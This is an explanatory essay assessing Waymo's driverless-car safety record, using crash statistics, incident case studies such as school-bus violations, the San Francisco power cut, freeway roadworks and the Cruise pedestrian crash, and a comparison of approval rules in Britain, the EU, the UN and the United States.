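By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. That is enough to estimate some of their crash rates directly, and they crash much less often than people do on the same streets. But Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses, blocked junctions during a power cut and entered roadworks on freeways, often several cars at a time, and hardly any of these incidents count as crashes.

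### Miles with a safety driver

Developers usually begin testing on public roads with a trained operator behind the wheel, who takes over if the car seems about to do something dangerous. This makes testing safer, but in a count of crashes, a mile in which the operator prevented a collision looks the same as a mile in which the car needed no help.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) estimated how many collisions Waymo's operators had prevented. The study covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with an operator on board. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done in the next few seconds by running the same software version on the car's position, speed and sensor data. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, Waymo used a separate model to predict how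 that person would have braked or swerved.

The cars actually touched another vehicle or person 20 times, sometimes very lightly. The simulations added 27 contacts that the operators had avoided, so the operators prevented 27 of 47, or 57%. Five of the eight most severe events, those bad enough to set off an airbag, were simulated. Counting only the actual contacts would have given a rate less than half of what Waymo expected without an operator.

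Counting every takeover would mislead in the opposite direction, because more than 99.9% of them led to no contact in the simulation. The 57% is also only the company's estimate for its own cars. Its models gave each road user a single reaction, whereas some real drivers would have braked sooner and others not at all. Other companies' operators may prevent a larger or smaller share.

Driverless miles avoid this problem, but Waymo had only 65,000 of them in the study. They included one collision, in which another car hit the Waymo from behind.

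### Counting only what people would report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025 the requirement covered any physical contact, and one company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report much less, and more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

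In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash, and two with too little information. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

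A crash was always reportable if an airbag deployed. If somebody complained of pain but then left the scene, the crash probably did not count. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they disagreed. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups to be cautious. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver.

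Those 64 crashes occurred in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

The method relies on judgement, but misjudgements are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The researchers set aside 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor to report. Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if about 139 of these (45%) had been reportable. Company reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, compared with 68% of the clearly reportable ones.

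The results by city are less precise. The ranges in this table follow from the number of Waymo crashes:

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Waymo compared with people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
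| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin figure provides almost no evidence of how well the cars drive there, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher.

Waymo's rates in the other three cities are fairly similar, so much of the difference between those cities comes from the human rates. The minimum damage for a crash to be included in police reports is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. The human figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, but Waymo drove mostly in the city. If driving in the city is riskier, the 35% understates Waymo's advantage.

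Crashes in the dark made up 41% of Waymo's total, compared with 27% for people. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive worse in the dark, because Teoh and colleagues had no figures for miles driven in darkness. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says the share of driving its cars do overnight is about four times the average person's. If, for example, people drove 20% of their miles in the dark and Waymo's cars drove 40%, Waymo's cars would have crashed about equally often per mile in darkness and in daylight, while people would have crashed about 50% more often per mile in darkness.

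### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers more than five times as many miles. Over the 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. The other counts below also come from Waymo's figures, and the ranges follow from the counts:

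| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer | 74% to 94% |

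The precision of a crash rate depends mainly on the number of crashes counted. If crashes happen independently, a count of n typically varies by about √n, so the relative uncertainty is about 1/√n. This uncertainty is 7% for 183 crashes and 58% for three. Three additional serious crashes would have doubled Waymo's serious-crash rate, though it would still have been about 90% below the human rate.

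More miles can make an unclear result clear. Teoh and colleagues counted only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's longer record, which counts crashes that injured a cyclist, gives a much narrower range, entirely below the human rate.

A large percentage reduction can also rest on little evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet that was just as safe as human drivers would still have had no such crashes about 15% of the time.

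Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For the most severe category, it also requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded a serious or fatal injury. The human crash rates come from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. It does not adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

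### Which human drivers?

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo's cars drive 70% of their miles there, the human rate adjusted to that mix is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1.4 would then be 50% below the unadjusted human rate but 71% below the adjusted one.

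The adjustment is reasonable, because a fair comparison needs a similar operational profile. But the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for the wider urban area is 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Compared with that, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of about 64% instead of 90%.

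Neither comparison fully accounts for differences between the conditions in which people and Waymo's cars drive. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because it has no suitable figures for how much people drive at each hour. Leaving out the time of day probably makes Waymo look worse, since its cars drive so much at night.

Empty cars lower injury rates because there are fewer people to get hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study. Fewer injuries are a real benefit of driverless cars, but they aren't evidence of better driving. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars don't lower its airbag figures, which also show a large reduction.

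Both comparisons use all human drivers as the benchmark, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average human drivers, but it does not establish that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a fleet safe.

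### Close to 275 million miles

Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. After one death, a fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and after two, about 578 million. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports to the end of 2024, but Waymo's figures to June 2026 combine deaths with serious injuries.

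The calculation also uses a human rate that is a poor match for the streets where Waymo drives. Kalra and Paddock used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the average for all American roads in 2013. In the cities that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the second counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need only 136 million miles to show that its rate was no higher than the human rate in those cities.

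At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars had been involved in one or none, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, but two would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

### Freeways, software releases and other companies

Waymo's comparison leaves out its freeway miles because there are still too few of them. Its results on city streets therefore cannot establish how safely its cars drive on freeways.

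Waymo's total also combines many software releases, which may not all be equally safe. Suppose one release had driven 20 million miles and caused serious-injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have added about four crashes, bringing the total to seven, and Waymo could still have reported 88% fewer than human drivers.

Most of the miles are recent, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The total rose by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* article "California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways" (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

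Waymo's results also can't be applied to other companies. The IIHS study includes 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from the study whether its cars crashed at a high rate or just drove a lot. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. California collects some mileage data, and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles in a year. But that total covers only one state, and many test miles are driven with a safety driver in the car.

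### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor crash, but most people would know that they had just hit someone and would not drive on before finding out where she was.

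The crash revealed the fault, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. NHTSA later announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully. Cruise lost its California permits for driverless testing and public service, according to the California State Assembly, and eventually stopped operating.

No examiner would stage this crash on a public road. Even a track test with a dummy pedestrian would probably end at impact and so miss the most unusual part of the failure, which came afterwards.

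### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The 20 August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

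All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the fault. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers identified the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. Waymo installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and of no collisions.

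If the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, it received roughly one citation for every 1.5 million miles. There were probably more violations than citations, but even if there were ten times as many, a 15-mile test would have had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. Even if the test included a school bus, the car might have stopped correctly, and the examiner might have concluded that it handled school buses correctly.

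People illegally pass school buses too, and Waymo looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. But a person who has stopped for a school bus and understands why is unlikely to drive on as a courtesy to its driver.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

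About 70 staff were available at any one time to help Waymo's entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. If, to invent an example, each request took a minute to answer and 140 cars sent one at the same moment, half of them would wait two minutes, and the queues behind them would grow. Some of the cars also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS pointed out, so the order in which staff freed them mattered.

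Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled during the December power outage, calling the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, later put it at over 1,500 robotaxis. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, since Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and move the car.

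Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure to manage the operation, not a software failure in the cars. A test of one car could hardly have revealed the problem, which appeared only when many cars needed help at once. A single car would have stopped at the dark signal, requested confirmation, received an answer within seconds and driven on. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

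Human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock, but they did not all depend on the same 70 people for advice, and a police officer could wave them through.

### Freeway roadworks

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks six times, five of them on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, which led to a pause in its freeway service.

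The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. The software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo found the problem from its cars' behaviour in service. It began installing new software on 16 June and reopening freeway routes on 25 June.

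Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, which suggests that cars with the same software made the same mistake in similar conditions. When that happens, a fleet can go a long time without an incident and then have several in one night.

The problem continued after the correction. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then restricted freeway driving elsewhere.

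A good short test should include roadworks, but one successful trip through a set of cones would have been weak evidence of how a Waymo car would handle a closed freeway ramp. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but most of those zones are presumably on ordinary streets.

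### Safer on average, with unusual failures

The crash rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they have driven so far. They show little about rare failures and nothing about failures that cause no crash. None of the known school-bus violations or freeway incursions of autumn 2025 and spring 2026 would have added a crash to Waymo's record, nor would a stalled car that delays a fire engine, unless something hit it.

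Incident reports can show how a system fails, but not whether it fails more often than people do. They are also biased, because news outlets report on a driverless car in a construction zone but usually not on a human driver there. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but often create new problems.

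Both findings can be true because an average combines different kinds of failure. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles, of which 3.9 result from ordinary lapses and 0.1 from misunderstanding a strange situation. An automated system might have 0.8 of the first kind and 0.4 of the second. It would crash 70% less often overall, but four times as often in strange situations. Replacing people with this system would prevent many injuries but also cause a few crashes that almost any person would have avoided.

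## What approval rules ask for

Regulators have to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself long before it has a crash record like Waymo's. In Britain, the European Union and the United States, no vehicle gets permission just by passing a driving test. British and European rules use supervised tests mainly to check evidence that the manufacturer has collected. The US federal government does not approve automated driving systems in advance.

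### Britain's "self-driving test"

The "self-driving test" in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a legal standard, not a road examination. A vehicle meets the standard if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally using that feature. The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle meets the standard, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

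The Act requires a statement of safety principles to guide this decision. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation published in June, includes a draft of the statement. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, following instructions from the emergency services and staying within the vehicle's design limits. The minimum standard is the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than the average for all human drivers because that average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

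One suggestion in workshops on the standard was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. But even good drivers are not always careful. In Fazakerley and Downing's study of that test, nearly half the candidates committed a serious or dangerous fault within 90 minutes. An assessor therefore needs to know how often a careful and competent driver makes mistakes, but the draft gives no figure.

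It relies on behaviour instead. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is the indirect route again, and it is open to Koopman's objection that a car that behaves well in every assessed situation may still misread an unfamiliar one. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary of State to assess every year how self-driving vehicles perform on the road.

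Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met such a target. A pilot fleet of 50 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover 2 million miles a year. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 1.5 injuries over that distance, and would have none in about one year out of five. A year without injuries would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers.

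The draft also says that any comparison with human drivers should cover similar places and circumstances, and should use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American results meet neither condition. Suppose that impaired, distracted and law-breaking drivers cover 10% of all miles but have half of the crashes. Everyone else then has 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the average crash rate. A fleet with 82% fewer crashes per mile than average would have only 68% fewer than these careful drivers. Comparing a fleet with careful drivers is sensible but hard, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

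Britain's scheme borrows from the ordinary driving test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles, have adapted the examiners' assessment framework into a set of skills for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

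Officials will first use the British framework to help assess applications for a pilot scheme that began in May 2026, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. Mondaq describes three layers of approval. The vehicle must be on an official list of self-driving vehicles, and the operator needs a special order exempting it from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. To carry paying passengers, the operator also needs a permit, which in London requires Transport for London's consent. The government aims to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

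### Audits, tests and reports in the European Union

A manufacturer in the EU needs *type approval*, which a national authority grants for a whole model of vehicle. For fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a review of the manufacturer's safety evidence, an audit of the company, physical tests and reports on vehicles in service.

The manufacturer must show that its system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. A system that was safer than people overall but crashed more often than they do in strange situations would still fail.

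The regulation suggests a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. Even 1,500 vehicles running day and night would take more than two years to log that many hours. The manufacturer therefore has to support such a claim mostly with simulation and engineering analysis, or justify a different measure.

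The authority then spot-checks the manufacturer's documents and tests selected claims. A few tests can be more useful for checking claims than for measuring a crash rate. If 5% of the checkable claims in a manufacturer's file were false, 20 random checks would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false claim, and finding one would cast doubt on the rest of the file. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 18%.

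Simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that suit the vehicle's operational design domain. Track tests include a pedestrian stepping out, a cyclist crossing and an obstacle that appears when the car in front swerves away. Road tests include roundabouts, roadworks and an officer directing traffic. The authority chooses details such as speeds and positions.

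Some of the pass marks are very precise. When another vehicle cuts in, an automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least:

v/(2b) + r + t/2

Here v is the closing speed, b is the assumed braking of 6 m/s², r is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and t is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. For a closing speed of 8.3 metres per second, or 19 mph, the limit is:

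8.3/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds

That corresponds to a gap of about 8 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds to react, so the standard for this familiar danger is well above what most people could manage.

The authority also simulates faults inside the system and checks how the vehicle handles problems such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator. Human driving tests include no comparable checks.

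A general safety rule can fail in an unusual case. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to aim to stop in the safest possible place after a collision. The Cruise car in San Francisco was pulling over when it dragged the pedestrian, so this rule might not have protected her.

Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report serious collisions immediately and certain other problems, such as driving outside the operational design domain, within a month. The one-month deadline also covers software changes that correct a significant new safety problem, so it would probably have applied to Waymo's school-bus fault even though nobody crashed. The manufacturer must also send the authority a yearly report.

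The EU also limits exposure by capping registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap only for cars that park themselves, at no more than 19 mph. For other uses, the cap keeps early fleets small, but unlike a cap under the staged approach, it does not rise as a fleet builds up a good record.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving. One is a UN regulation for countries that use type approval, including EU members and Japan. The other is a global technical regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules.

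The first text, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the main requirements:

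| Part | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | The company has working processes for controlling risk, from design to daily operation |
| Safety case | Its claims, arguments and evidence establish that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| Testing | Simulation, track tests and road tests cover the conditions that the system can reasonably expect to meet |
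| Monitoring in service | The company tracks performance after launch and reports significant safety events |

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the other three parts. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text sets no explicit performance figures. Companies therefore have no fixed test to tune their systems to, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Countries that apply the UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient decision in one can affect roads in another.

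Proposed guidance lets manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain the choice (GlobalAutoRegs). One company might use crash statistics and another a list of good driving behaviours. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a manufacturer to investigate the cause of any collision during road testing and to show, before approval, that it had corrected whatever in its system contributed to the collision.

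China's representative told the UN working group in January that the country is writing its own regulation, based on the global text but with more detailed requirements.

### Self-certification and state permits in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can later test a vehicle, investigate defects and order a recall. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. A robotaxi's certification therefore does not cover how well its software drives.

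States traditionally decide who may drive. In its guidance for state lawmakers, NHTSA keeps responsibility for vehicle design and performance and leaves drivers and vehicle operation to the states. An automated driving system does not fit neatly into this division because it is both part of the vehicle and its driver.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bans autonomous driving on public roads except as state law and regulations permit. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the vehicles to the public. Companies support their applications mainly with their own testing, and the DMV does not give the car a road test like the one it gives people applying for a driver's license.

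Federal policy slowly began to change in 2026. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the draft global regulation. Countries that have signed the underlying agreement should now try to adopt all or part of the text, or explain why they cannot. In October, NHTSA gave the UN drafting group a list of possible chapters on subjects such as safety cases, roadworks and driverless deployment (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

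American law may make a safety case difficult to adopt because it requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its product complies. A braking distance easily meets that condition, but whether an argument about rare hazards is convincing depends much more on the reader's judgement.

### A national driving test

Liu has proposed a national driving test for automated vehicles, and Mcity's two-part assessment is an obvious model for it. The United States relies on self-certification, which includes no independent check. A national test would add one and would keep clearly unfit systems off the road in every state.

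A driving test for an automated car would have to be much longer than a human test. In Mcity's simulation, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. A system with that crash rate has a 96% chance of completing a 13-mile drive without a crash, but only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 miles. A car with the human crash rate of three per million miles would complete 1,000 miles without a crash 99.7% of the time. A test of that length, in simulation or with a safety driver, could set a useful minimum standard.

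The test would do little to distinguish a system as safe as human drivers from one twice as safe or half as safe, since all three would nearly always pass. It would also be unlikely to detect a fault like the one Waymo had with school buses. A pass therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of safety, though these limits aren't arguments against having a test.

The details of the test are a harder problem, because manufacturers need to know them exactly to certify their own vehicles, and could then tune their systems to the test. If regulators drew the cases at random instead, an independent tester would have to run the final examination, which would be a considerable change from self-certification.

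Some safety advocates would start with the company's evidence instead. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) has regulators check whether qualified independent auditors have approved the applicant's safety case. An audit might reveal that a company had ignored a rare hazard, while a driving test might show that a car with a convincing safety case brakes too late for pedestrians. There is a good case for requiring both, as the EU does.

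### Software updates and withdrawal

The three systems differ most in what officials do before launch:

| | Who tests | After a software update | How permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, under the Act | The manufacturer, with government assessment | The company responsible must ensure that the vehicle still satisfies the self-driving test | The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
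| European Union | The manufacturer, then the authority or its technical service | The manufacturer must go back to the authority if the change affects the approval | The authority can withdraw approval |
| United States | The manufacturer | The company needs no federal approval | NHTSA can order a recall, and a state can suspend or restrict its permit |

None of these systems automatically requires a complete new driving test after every update. In the EU, each approved version of the software has an identification number, and the manufacturer must show that it has a sound process for managing updates. So the authority relies partly on the company to recognise which changes matter. The company may not foresee a change's effects, as happened with the Waymo release that caused the school-bus fault.

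Auditing the update process is more practical than repeating every test, but an audit would have to be very convincing to replace new driving evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor who was 99% sure that an update had made nothing worse still needed 19 million more miles without a death. A company's history of updates, especially how often past updates introduced new faults, would make an audit more convincing. The EU's yearly reports could supply some of that information.

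In the EU, the certificate for the company's safety management system lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw the certificate sooner if it finds major failings that the company does not immediately correct. The company can then lose its vehicle approval too. A driving examiner has no comparable power over the school that taught a bad driver.

Regulators can sometimes restrict a fleet to certain roads instead of banning it entirely. California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars, for example, covers only freeways. A partial ban is reasonable when the fault affects only one kind of road. If the same software could fail in a similar way on other roads, the regulator needs evidence about those roads too.
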